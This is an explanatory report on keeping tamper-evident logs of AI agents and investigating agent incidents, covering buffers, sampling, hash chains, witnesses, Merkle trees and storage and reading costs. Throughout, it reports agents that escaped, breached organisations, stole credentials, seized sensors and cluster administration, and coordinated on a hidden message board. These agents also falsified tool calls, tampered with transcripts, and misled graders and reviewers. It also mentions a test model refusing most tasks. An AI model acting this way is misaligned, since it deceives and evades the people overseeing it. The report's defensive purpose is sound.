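TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, describes three other incidents that took months to come to light. Anthropic says 72 days passed before anyone noticed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on July 18. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after agents had gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. Google took about four months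 to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A breach in April would have been disclosed 91 to 120 days after it happened.

Only the 72-day figure measures the time to detection. The other figures run until a company notified someone, confirmed the breach or disclosed it, and the company may have known for some time by then. They are therefore upper limits on how long the AI companies needed to keep their own records. For the victims, however, the notification date may matter more. Unless Services Australia noticed the intrusion itself, it needed to keep its access logs for at least 84 days to still have them when it first had reason to check them.

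The victims' logs are especially important because they are often the only records that the agent and its operator do not control. TechRadar criticises the October practices for naming the model, harness, host and network as places to monitor but leaving out accounts and access tokens, which an agent uses to get into someone else's system. An organisation that has never run an agent can still keep its own access logs for longer.

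In the Anthropic tests, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the machines connected to the live internet, although the models were told they were in an offline simulation. An operator who mistakenly believes the machines are offline has little reason to set an alert for outbound traffic or keep the network logs for long. A logging policy based on what agents are supposed to be able to do will tend to be weakest where that assumption is wrong.

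These cases are too few and too unusual to give a typical delay. Journalists are more likely to write about long delays, which makes delays look longer than they usually are. Limits on how long companies keep records have the opposite effect. When a company discovers an incident by searching old records, the delay cannot be longer than the time it kept those records, and an incident whose traces had already expired may never be counted. A company that deletes content after 30 days could find that all its known incidents were less than 30 days old, and wrongly conclude that 30 days is enough.

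### Rolling buffers

A rolling buffer keeps the most recent detailed data and continually overwrites the oldest. When a trigger goes off, the system saves the buffer's contents and continues recording, so the investigator also gets the period just before the trigger. Event data recorders in cars work this way. They hold a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, and save it when the car crashes. A few seconds are enough because the car's sensors register a crash almost instantly and much of what explains it happened just beforehand.

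For agents, the buffer has to be longer than the time between the misbehaviour and the alert. With monitoring as fast as in the September escape, one hour of forensic-level data would have covered everything from the escape onwards, and probably some of the reasoning that led to it. For the alert of July 19, the buffer would have needed to hold 11 days of data just to reach back to the new message board, which amounts to routine retention.

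A buffer with a fixed size also covers less time when the agent is busy. A 3.6 GB buffer covers an hour if the agent produces 1 MB of records per second, but only six minutes at 10 MB per second. An agent could overwrite the evidence on purpose by printing large amounts of useless text, or by accident during an attack. Limiting the buffer by time instead of size avoids this if there is enough spare storage for a burst. The buffer should also be on a different machine from the agent, because a container reset could otherwise erase it before anyone freezes it.

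### Tail sampling

Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their traces. With head sampling, the system decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, usually at random. With tail sampling, it stores every trace temporarily and decides when the run ends. It might keep full traces of all runs with a refused permission, an unfamiliar network address or an unusual cost, plus a random 5% of the rest, and reduce the remaining traces to metadata.

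The advantage is that the rule can be based on the whole run. If an agent behaves normally for two hours and then tries to disable a monitor, the full trace of those two hours is kept. A logging switch would capture only what came after the attempt.

But the rule only helps if a run triggers it, and agent B's purchase of headsets from seller X probably would not have. The order succeeded, it was within the spending limit, and no tool reported an error. The system would have discarded the messages that evening, a week before the accounts department noticed the problem. The first note in May probably would not have triggered the rule either, because the agent that left it used an account it was allowed to use and the write succeeded.

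Tail sampling also evaluates each run separately, which is a serious weakness when agents work together. If the system discards 50 runs on Monday and finds on Tuesday that the 51st was exchanging messages with them, it cannot recover their side of the conversation. The random sample helps a little. Among 1,200 agents, a 5% sample would keep about 60 full transcripts, very likely enough to reveal that a message board existed, but it would have only a 5% chance of including the agent that first found the Hugging Face credentials.

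Long runs are a practical problem because some agents in July ran for days, and the system would have had to store everything until they finished. If an agent crashes or someone kills it, its run may never reach the point where the system decides whether to keep its logs. The system should therefore keep the logs of unfinished runs by default.

### Halt the agents or let them continue unlogged?

Raising the logging level can overload the recorders. Incidents often bring a burst of activity, and the higher level multiplies the data each action produces. A log store that easily handles routine traffic may therefore fail within minutes of the declaration, so the company should test it at the forensic level with every agent running.

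If a recorder fails anyway, the company can halt the agents or let them continue without a complete log. The argument for halting is strongest when the agents might have caused the failure. After OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool on July 19, nobody could have safely assumed that a sensor that stopped reporting had an ordinary fault. If agents can continue without a log, they can act unobserved by disabling it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices call for shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, and for operators to check that logging works before restarting the agents.

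However, most recorder failures have ordinary causes, such as a full disk or an expired certificate. An agent that schedules ambulances can do more harm by stopping than by working for ten minutes without a full log. A strict rule that stops the agent whenever logging fails also lets an attacker shut everything down easily by flooding the log store. And if the rule causes an outage every few weeks, staff will be tempted to switch it off, which would leave the company with no protection in a real emergency.

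Each harness can hold records locally until the central store recovers, and switch to a lower logging level if space runs short. For example, 10 GB of free space lasts about 33 minutes if the harness writes 5 MB per second at the forensic level, but more than two days if it writes 50 KB per second at the metadata level. The harness should discard the bulky content first and keep the metadata, and it should log how many records it discarded and when. Microsoft's toolkit and Kubernetes instead discard whole events when their queues are full, which may remove the only sign that an action took place.

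The harness can also restrict the agents while the recorder is down. An agent could keep reading files and drafting text, but could not send payments, delete data or contact new addresses. But if the agent can tamper with its own harness, the local records and the restrictions are both unreliable, and a control outside the agent's machine has to stop it.

The choice should therefore depend on how much harm a halt would do and on whether the agents could have disabled the recorder. Agents in a test of hacking skill should stop as soon as a recorder fails, because a halt would only waste some computing time and delay the result, and agents trained to break into systems could have disabled the recorder. The ambulance scheduler should continue with restrictions while a dispatcher checks its decisions, and the company should set a time limit after which people take over completely.

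## How can the records be kept from being altered or deleted?

The best way to protect a log is to send each record straight to a recorder that the agent has no permission to change. Cryptography is the second-best protection. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* considers it impractical to stop whoever holds a log from altering or destroying it, and aims only to make alterations detectable. If an agent wipes the only copy, an investigator with even a perfect detection method will learn only that records are missing.

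### Where to put the recorder

The harness needs permission only to add records to the log. With this write-only access, it cannot read, change or delete what it has already sent. An intruder who takes over the harness at 14:00 can send misleading records from then on, but cannot change or delete the ones from 13:00. The recorder should itself assign each record an arrival time and sequence number, because a compromised harness may supply false ones.

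The recorder also needs its own administrators, because if the people who run the agents' machines can delete the log, so can an agent that takes over one of their accounts. The July agents became administrators of the cluster that ran OpenAI's package service. Write-once storage, which prevents records from being changed or deleted before a set date, further protects against stolen accounts. A second copy with another provider protects against the loss of the first.

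Sharif lets an agent write its own records at the two lowest of five trust levels, and recommends an independent recorder with its own signing key at the other three. The draft gives three examples of independent recorders: a gateway that writes a record before it forwards a request, a process next to the agent that intercepts its actions, and an outside monitor that receives notifications. The monitor is the weakest because it misses any action that isn't reported to it. A gateway works best if it holds the only credentials for the outside service. For example, an agent that can reach the bank only through the gateway cannot make a payment without the gateway recording it.

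Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of the software, but the agent's operator usually owns the recorder and may well have such an incentive.

A gateway also misses what happens on the agent's own machine. In *Show HN*, Brian Kuan says his small open-source recorder, halo-record, runs inside the agent's program because a proxy would not see the agent read a database or write a file. But anything that goes wrong in the program can also affect a recorder running inside it. For agents that can do serious harm, a company should also use a gateway and keep the operating system's log.

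### The hash chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value such as zero.

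SHA-256 is too slow to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the payment in pounds, and keeps the last three digits. The log holds five payments, and someone later changes the third from £920 to £520.

| Record | Payment | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 120 | 120 |
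| 2 | £450 | 890 | 890 |
| 3 | £920, changed to £520 | 850 | 450 |
| 4 | £75 | 525 | 725 |
| 5 | £310 | 735 | 135 |

For record 3, the original calculation was 37 × 890 + 920 = 33,850, which gives 850. With the altered payment, the result is 33,450, which gives 450. Anyone who recomputes the chain will see that record 3 no longer matches its fingerprint. If the person who made the edit also replaces 850 with 450, record 3 matches but record 4 doesn't, because its fingerprint depended on the old value. The mismatch moves down the chain until someone has replaced every later fingerprint. (The toy function has an obvious flaw: changing £920 to £1,920 leaves the fingerprint the same. SHA-256 does not have this problem.)

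Fingerprints also change if software merely rearranges the fields of a record. Sharif's draft and halo-record convert each record to a standard form before hashing it, so that harmless differences in layout do not look like tampering.

### Rebuilding the chain, and why a witness is needed

Someone who controls the whole log can change record 3 and then replace the last three fingerprints with 450, 725 and 135, which makes the chain consistent again. This is quick even for a long log. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), recording each event in a chained log took about 48 microseconds on an ordinary computer. At that speed, rebuilding a million records would take less than a minute. Signing the records does not help against the operator, who normally has the signing key and can sign the new versions too.

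A chain without a witness can reveal accidental damage, or tampering by someone who can change only part of the log. It can't reveal tampering by the operator who holds it, because the operator can edit a record and then rebuild the chain. Yet according to the documentation of *halo-record*, a chain held by the operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, though not that the log is complete. A reader raised this problem when Kuan presented the project on the forum Hacker News in July 2026.

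A witness is an outside party that regularly receives a checkpoint, which is the log's length and latest fingerprint. In the example, the witness would hold the numbers 5 and 735. The rebuilt chain has five records but ends in 135, so anyone who compares it with the witness's checkpoint will discover the change. If the operator had deleted a record instead, the length would be wrong as well. The witness learns nothing about the payments.

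The operator can still change records made since the last checkpoint, so longer intervals between checkpoints leave more of the log exposed. Checkpoints should follow a fixed schedule so that the protection doesn't depend on someone suspecting a problem. OpenAI copied the agents' message board a week after the attack, which left some doubt about whether agents had altered it in the meantime. If OpenAI had chained the entries as they arrived and sent a daily checkpoint to an outside party, investigators could have checked everything written up to July 13 for alterations.

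A witness run by the operator will convince nobody else. On Hacker News, another reader objected that no well-known organisation was hosting a witness for halo-record. Kuan agreed, and wondered whether an audit firm or a standards body could host one. He has an interest in the answer, because he hopes to fund the project by selling a witness service. Until a well-known organisation hosts one, a customer can act as the witness, since storing two numbers an hour costs almost nothing. Kuan also argues that a skipped checkpoint is itself evidence against the operator. But a network fault can also cause a missed checkpoint, so this works only if the customer notices the gap and the contract specifies what happens next.

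An operator could also keep two versions of a log and show one to its customer and the other to a regulator. Each version would match the checkpoints that its audience had received. Crosby and Wallach propose that the people who check the log exchange their checkpoints, and assume that at least one of these people is honest. In an Internet-Draft from August, Mih (2026) proposes that the witness check each checkpoint against earlier ones from the same log before keeping or countersigning it.

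Many formats exist for chained records, but trusted witnesses seem much harder to find. IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, says that neither chaining nor signing records of agents' actions is new, and names at least four other drafts that do one or both.

### Forward integrity

A witness offers no protection for the records written since its last checkpoint. Forward integrity protects these records too, as long as the threat is an intruder who arrives later. The recorder attaches to each record a code that depends on a secret key, and replaces the key after every record:

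*t*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), then *K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ), then erase *K*ᵢ

A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. In 1997, Bellare and Yee proposed using keys that change over time for audit logs. They worked out the theory behind these keys in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

Suppose an agent takes over the logging machine just before record 1,001 and finds the current key, *K*₁₀₀₁. It can compute all later keys, so it can forge any record from then on. But to alter record 900 without leaving a trace, it would need *K*₉₀₀, which the machine has erased. Computing *K*₉₀₀ from *K*₁₀₀₁ would mean reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. An auditor who has kept the first key somewhere safe can compute all the others and check every record.

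*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and prevents an intruder who takes over the logging machine from reading earlier entries, or from altering or deleting them undetected. Making the entries unreadable is useful for agents' logs, which often contain passwords and customers' messages.

The machine must actually erase the old keys. A backup or memory snapshot may contain the key in use when it was made, and an intruder who finds it can forge every record from that point on. A company that takes snapshots at the forensic level should therefore keep them out of the agents' reach.

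Forward integrity also doesn't protect against a dishonest operator who has kept the first key. Crosby and Wallach explain that the method assumes the logging machine is honest until someone takes it over, whereas they distrust it from the start. If a log ends at record 950, the keys don't show whether there were 50 more. To find out, an investigator needs the log's length stored elsewhere, or a rule that the recorder writes an entry every minute even when nothing happens.

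### Merkle trees

Checking one record against a witness's fingerprint can be slow with a hash chain, because the auditor has to process every record after it. If the dispute concerns the tenth record in a log of a million, the auditor has to process almost the whole log. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by combining the records' fingerprints in pairs.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. Their fingerprints are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F together gives G, and hashing C and G together gives H, the root of the tree. A witness has to store only H. To prove that record 1 is in the log, the operator hands over the record together with B and G. The auditor hashes the record to get A, combines A with B to get C, combines C with G, and checks that the result is H. The auditor never needs to see the other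 three records.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one of them takes 20 hashes. With SHA-256, the hashes take up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, plus the record itself. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving a random event's place in a log of 80 million events could take 800 MB with a hash chain, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

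The prototype logged 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. At the lower speed, it could have logged all 1.2 million entries of the July message board in about 11 minutes.

An operator can also use a Merkle tree to prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. The operator supplies just enough of the tree to compute both yesterday's root and today's. If it cannot, it has changed or removed something. A witness can therefore check each new checkpoint without receiving the log. With a hash chain, the witness would have to read every record added since the last checkpoint.

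Websites' security certificates already rely on this method. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand proof that the log includes the certificate. If the log fails to supply this proof, that is evidence that something is wrong with it. An agent's operator could give customers a similar receipt after each important action. But somebody has to ask for the proofs, since, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected if nobody audits the log.

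### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine these methods in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. The prototype intercepts each tool call and records what the model proposed, which rules allowed it, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the documents the agent used, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. It stores the full text separately. The operator can encrypt each event with a different key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can be given only those three keys.

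The recorder chains the records and groups them into batches, by default of 100. For each batch it builds a Merkle tree with root *M*ₜ, and then links the batches:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It publishes the 32-byte value *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. The blockchain serves as the witness. If an entire batch disappears, the next batch no longer matches the one that now precedes it.

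In tests with 10,000 simulated events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. It therefore added about 27 microseconds, though the paper describes the full 47.6 as added time. Either figure is negligible next to a tool call that takes seconds. About one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain entry, which a finished product could do in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, not counting the blockchain's copy of the published values.

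Larger batches cost less to publish but leave records unprotected for longer. The paper gives these estimates for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

| Events per batch | Time between publications | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

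Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and then assumed prices for it, so real costs could differ considerably.

They also tampered with the log at ten positions to test each layer of protection. The hash chain alone exposed nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later record contained that event's fingerprint. Adding the Merkle trees exposed all ten. Only the published values exposed a fork, a second, internally consistent version of the log.

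These results show that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. Each rate comes from ten positions in a single run, and the edits that the chain exposed were made without rebuilding it. The Merkle trees likewise help only if the attacker cannot also replace the stored fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if someone takes over the machine and cuts the log short, detecting this requires a copy kept elsewhere.

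Most companies probably also do not need a blockchain. The paper says that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that an agreed witness may be cheaper and simpler when two companies already work together. The blockchain is most useful in disputes between parties that never agreed on a witness. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in roughly that position in July, although they cooperated. The experiments did not compare the blockchain with any other kind of witness.

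A published fingerprint also cannot be used to recover a lost record. If the operator loses the stored text or refuses to hand over the keys, the blockchain shows only that some record existed. An operator could delay publishing fingerprints while it decides which records to keep, and no one would notice unless they were watching for delays.

The prototype leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this reasoning varies between models, may contain private or proprietary material, and may be something the model provider forbids customers to log. These are reasonable reasons to keep it out of a record that many parties will see. But the July investigators relied on the agents' reasoning, so a company should store it separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain.

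### halo-record

Kuan's halo-record is a more modest example that a developer can try in a few minutes. One line of Python wraps the agent, and the package writes one line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that the package had about 5,300 lines of code in August 2026, few enough for a cautious customer to read before installing it. In the demonstration, the user deletes a line from the file and reloads the report, which flags the tampering. The check needs no key or account, so a customer can run it without the vendor's permission.

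Every record also has a tag for its source. A record the package captured as the agent acted is stronger evidence than one imported later from another monitoring tool, because someone could have changed the imported data before it entered the chain. Few logging formats make this distinction, but it would be useful in others.

The package removes anything that looks like a password or personal data, then stores fingerprints and shortened summaries of the arguments instead of the raw text. It finds passwords and personal data by pattern matching, which will miss some secrets and remove some harmless text.

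According to Kuan, most users in August were engineers and security researchers trying it out. He expects vendors to adopt it because it helps them close sales, and says insurers are beginning to ask about such records. There is little evidence yet of how it performs in a real dispute.

### What a sound chain does not prove

A chain with a reliable witness shows that its records have not changed since the checkpoint, but not that every event was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, so that an operator could not secretly replace the recorder with one that skips events. They have not built this, and it would not cover actions that bypass the gateway.

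A chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a harness reports a payment of £520 when the agent paid £920, the chain will preserve the false figure. The falsified tool calls in the July transcripts would have passed every integrity check if the recorder had chained them as they arrived.

A checkpoint shows that a record existed by a certain moment, but the record's timestamp could still give any earlier time. Sharif recommends comparing an agent's timestamps with those in replies from outside services. A reply can also help establish the earliest time a record could have been written. For example, a record that contains a bank's reference number for a payment can't have been written before the bank issued that number.

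### Checking independent records against each other

The best way to find missing or false entries is to compare different systems' records of the same event. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the software holding an agent's credentials and the service receiving its request may be separate parties. Together with the host (the machine where the tool runs), they provide three logs to compare.

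Suppose a company compares the three logs for each payment an agent may have made:

| Harness's log | Host's log | Bank's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Connection to the bank | Payment | The payment happened as recorded |
| Payment | Connection to the bank | Nothing | The bank did not process the request, or its log is incomplete |
| Payment | Nothing | Nothing | The tool failed before it sent anything, or the harness's entry is false |
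| Nothing | Connection to the bank | Payment | A script paid without going through the harness, or the harness lost the record |
| Nothing | Nothing | Payment | Someone used the agent's key on another machine |

None of these patterns is conclusive alone, but an investigator can use each one to decide where to look next. In the last case, for example, the bank's log may contain the internet address the request came from.

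Matching records by amount and time works badly when an agent makes fifty identical payments in a minute, so the harness should send its own reference number with each request, and the service should store it. The host's log usually doesn't show the payment amounts, because the connection is encrypted and the log records only where data went, when, and how much was sent.

Comparing two logs can also give an estimate of how many records are missing from both. Suppose the harness recorded 900 calls to a service, the service recorded 800, and 750 appear in both logs. The harness recorded 750 of the service's 800 calls, or 93.75%. If the two logs lose records independently, the harness probably also recorded about 93.75% of all calls, so the estimated total is 900 ÷ 0.9375 = 960. Together the logs contain 950 different calls, so about ten are probably missing from both.

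This estimate is too low if the same cause removes records from both logs, which can happen even when the logs look independent. If the harness and the host send their records through the same forwarding program to the same store, one fault or one intruder can remove an event from both. A useful test is whether any single account, human or agent, could alter all the copies. The outside service's log usually passes this test, if the company obtains it before it expires.

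The company should compare the logs automatically every day. It would then discover a broken recorder within a day, and could still ask the bank for records from that period. Timeouts and retries will produce some mismatches every day, so the company also needs to decide how many are normal. It should investigate any sudden increase, and any unexplained payment, even a single one.

Reasoning is harder to verify this way, since neither the host nor the bank receives it. If an outside provider runs the model and keeps its outputs, the company can compare them with the harness's transcript. A match would show that nobody changed the reasoning after the model produced it.

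## What does it cost to store and read every message and all telemetry?

Writing a log record may delay the agent, and storing it takes disk space. Searching the records requires either an index or a slow pass through the whole store. Reading them takes a person's time, or money to have a model read them. Reading is usually by far the most expensive of these, so a company that deletes text to reduce storage bills is often saving money in the wrong place.

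Suppose an agent works for two hours and makes 200 model calls, each followed by a tool call. At each step, the harness writes three records, one each for the model call, the permission decision and the tool's result, for a total of 600 records.

### Delay to the agent

The Agent Flight Recorder needed about 48 microseconds per record, so 600 records over two hours would add about 0.03 seconds. The delay grows if the harness sends each record to another machine and waits for a reply. If each reply takes 20 milliseconds, the agent would take 12 seconds longer over the two hours, which few users would notice.

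Waiting for a reply to each event is impractical for telemetry. A machine that produces 50 events per second and waits 20 milliseconds for each reply would spend all its time waiting. It has to send events in batches while the agent keeps working, so a crash loses the last unsent batch. With a batch every five seconds, that could be 250 events, possibly including those needed to explain the crash. A sensible compromise is for the harness to wait for a reply before a payment or deletion and send everything else in batches.

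### The storage sum

Models process text in tokens, which are often parts of words and average roughly 4 bytes each in English. Suppose the agent's input grows steadily from 5,000 tokens at the first call to 105,000 at the last. If the harness saves every input whole, it saves

200 × (5,000 + 105,000) ÷ 2 = 11,000,000 tokens, or about 44 MB.

Most of this is repetition, since the harness stores the first 5,000 tokens 200 times. If it stores only what is new at each call, the total is 105,000 tokens, or about 0.42 MB. An investigator can see what the model received at call 120 by joining the first input and everything added up to that call.

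The difference grows with the length of the run. If the agent made 400 calls and its input kept growing at the same rate, saving every input in full would take 168 MB, almost four times as much. Saving only the new text would take 0.82 MB, about twice as much.

Reconstructing the model's inputs from the log works only if the harness also logs what it removes. When it compacts the conversation, it has to save the summary and note which messages the summary replaced. A hash of each full input lets reviewers check the reconstruction, and 200 hashes of 32 bytes each take only 6.4 KB.

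The harness may also have to save the model's reasoning separately. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, the harness gave the model its earlier messages at each call but not its earlier reasoning, so nobody could have recovered that reasoning from later inputs. At 1,000 tokens per call, the reasoning would take 0.8 MB, about twice as much as the rest of the text.

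Telemetry takes up far more space than messages. At an assumed 50 events per second and 500 bytes per event, a two-hour run produces 180 MB. If the company keeps only one event per second on average, it stores 3.6 MB.

The table shows the totals for a company that has 10,000 such runs a day and keeps the records for 90 days, so it stores records of 900,000 runs at a time. The assumptions are 512 bytes per metadata record (the Agent Flight Recorder's figure) and a storage price of $0.025 per gigabyte per month.

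| Level | One run | 900,000 runs | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.31 MB | 0.28 TB | $7 |
| Content | 0.73 MB | 0.65 TB | $16 |
| Forensic, with selected telemetry | 5.1 MB | 4.6 TB | $115 |
| Forensic, with all telemetry | 182 MB | 163 TB | $4,100 |

Going from the metadata level to the content level adds $9 a month to this company's storage bill. There may be good reasons not to keep the text of messages, but the price of storage isn't one, since the company would hardly notice the difference even if the real price were ten times higher.

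The forensic rows leave out snapshots. A 2 GB copy of a machine's memory takes 11 times as much space as all the telemetry from a run, and one copy per run would cost $45,000 a month, so it makes sense to take snapshots only in an emergency. If the agent worked from screenshots, one half-megabyte image per call would add 100 MB per run, far more than the text takes.

### Which telemetry is worth keeping?

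The company should keep identity events, network connections and permission events in full. Identity events include logins and the creation or use of accounts and keys. Permission events show what the system allowed or refused, and who changed the rules. These events are much rarer than performance measurements, and an investigator usually can't infer them from anything else.

The July incident supports this choice. The June 27 alert came from network activity, and the July 19 alert came from unusual identity-related requests. OpenAI has since planned a common monitoring baseline for its research systems that covers identity and access, networking, and the control plane (the part of a cluster that determines what runs where). It is also adding sensors on individual machines to detect activity such as attempts to gain higher privileges.

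Heartbeats, the regular signals a program sends to show that it is still running, suit summarising well. One heartbeat per second produces 7,200 records in two hours, but the system can replace them with a start time, an end time and a list of gaps. It can also record a metric such as free disk space only when the value changes.

A summary of heartbeat messages must keep the exact times of any gaps. According to Wijk and colleagues, one of the July agents set up automatic heartbeats on the board so that the others could tell when a container had reset from the time the messages stopped. A summary such as "7,190 of 7,200 heartbeats received" would have left out that time.

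Totals can hide what a machine was doing. A count of 4,000 connections in an hour could mean that it downloaded packages from one server 4,000 times, which is routine, or that it tried 4,000 different machines once each, which is a sweep of the network. A summary that also counts distinct destinations would tell these apart, but only if someone thought to include that count before the system discarded the details.

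Discarding everything below a certain severity is riskier still. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, describes reconnaissance that showed up as low-confidence probes, each too weak to trigger an escalation. A system that deleted weak signals would have deleted the whole pattern. Such a system should at least keep a daily count of these events for each agent and destination.

The July 5 alert followed the failure of the package service, the kind of event that shows up in routine availability data. The monitoring software should therefore apply its alert rules to the raw data before summarising it.

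### Searching

At one gigabyte per second, a computer can scan the company's content-level store in about 11 minutes. Scanning a store that also holds all the telemetry would take 45 hours. An index avoids the scan, but services that build one often charge for every gigabyte they take in. At an assumed $0.50 per gigabyte, indexing everything would cost about $27,000 a month, compared with about $110 for the content level. The company could index the text and the selected telemetry, and keep the rest in cheap storage sorted by machine and time.

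A keyword search is fast and easy to check, but it finds only text stored in readable form. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files on the agents' message board. More than three-quarters were compressed with gzip, and the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. Searching the raw entries for a word inside one of those files would have found nothing, so the investigators first had to reassemble and decode the files.

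Searches can also return many false matches. The investigators looked for messages from "trip-wires", scripts that agents left behind to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. Pattern matching found 351 candidates, but the investigators believe most were false positives.

### Reading costs far more than storing

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, it costs about 31 cents for a model to read the text and reasoning of a single run once. Reading 10,000 runs a day would cost about $92,000 a month, roughly 800 times as much as storing the same runs with selected telemetry.

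If the monitor rereads the agent's entire input after every call, it processes 11 million tokens per run instead of about 300,000, and the price rises to $11 per run, or $110,000 a day. The storage calculation includes the same repetition. Some providers charge less for text that their model has recently processed. Having a model read all the raw telemetry would cost even more, about $45 per run, so ordinary software has to filter the telemetry before a model reads any of it.

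An investigation costs more than routine monitoring because investigators have to return to the same records with new questions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a model) in six days, or roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. They covered 12 searches of the full set for different kinds of behaviour, as well as work such as tracing messages and estimating times.

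Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million, the whole set was 6.5 billion tokens. Storing it would take 26 GB and cost 65 cents a month. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 160 working years to read it.

Processing speed also constrained the investigators. OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. Twelve passes through 6.5 billion tokens would take more than 32 hours at the first limit, which is most of a two-day visit, and a little over three hours at the last. An outside investigator should therefore negotiate processing speed as well as access to the records.

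Even then, the investigators could not keep up with the AI's output, and paying for more AI reading would not have helped. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 searches, including one for attempts to evade security monitoring, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

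### How reliable are AI readers?

Wijk and colleagues describe several errors they caught. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts with falsified calls but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

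Their tests give some idea of accuracy. Their analysis agent traced three of 15 messages in the first set of transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same set more carefully and traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of the messages that could be traced and made the set look less complete than it was. The agent that later traced 93 of 100 messages in the larger set had instructions to search exhaustively. But tracing a message is easier than judging behaviour, because the wording usually gives the reader something definite to look for.

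Judgements of behaviour depended heavily on the instructions. One search classified at least 20% of the agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria classified around 50% that way. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should also publish the criteria.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were investigating. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had written a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

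The investigators also could not rule out that the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was deliberately deceiving them. The same model ran about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators worried that reading about agents working together might make it more inclined to protect them. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. A second model from a different developer would be a useful check, though two models can miss the same things.

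Transcripts may also contain text written to fool a model. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes printed misleading output to influence the automated grader. An AI investigator that later reads the transcript will see the same text.

Despite this, Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation without AI would have been infeasible in the time they had. They also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. AI readers are therefore good at finding passages for people to examine, but much less suitable for deciding what happened.

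Metadata alone can be enough to reveal a problem before an investigator pays for AI to read the transcripts. In an earlier project, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from hacking tests of nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts, then counted messages and tool calls across the whole set. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. It had used the tool for submitting answers mainly to refuse, calling it 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The model had not attempted many of the tasks, so its low score was weak evidence of its ability.

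The institute then used keyword searches and had a language model label individual messages in a subset of the transcripts. To keep the results readable, the institute treated the labels as accurate, but it acknowledged that validating them would have been better. The labelling model had no access to the agents' reasoning or tool calls, so it would probably have missed a plan spread over several steps.

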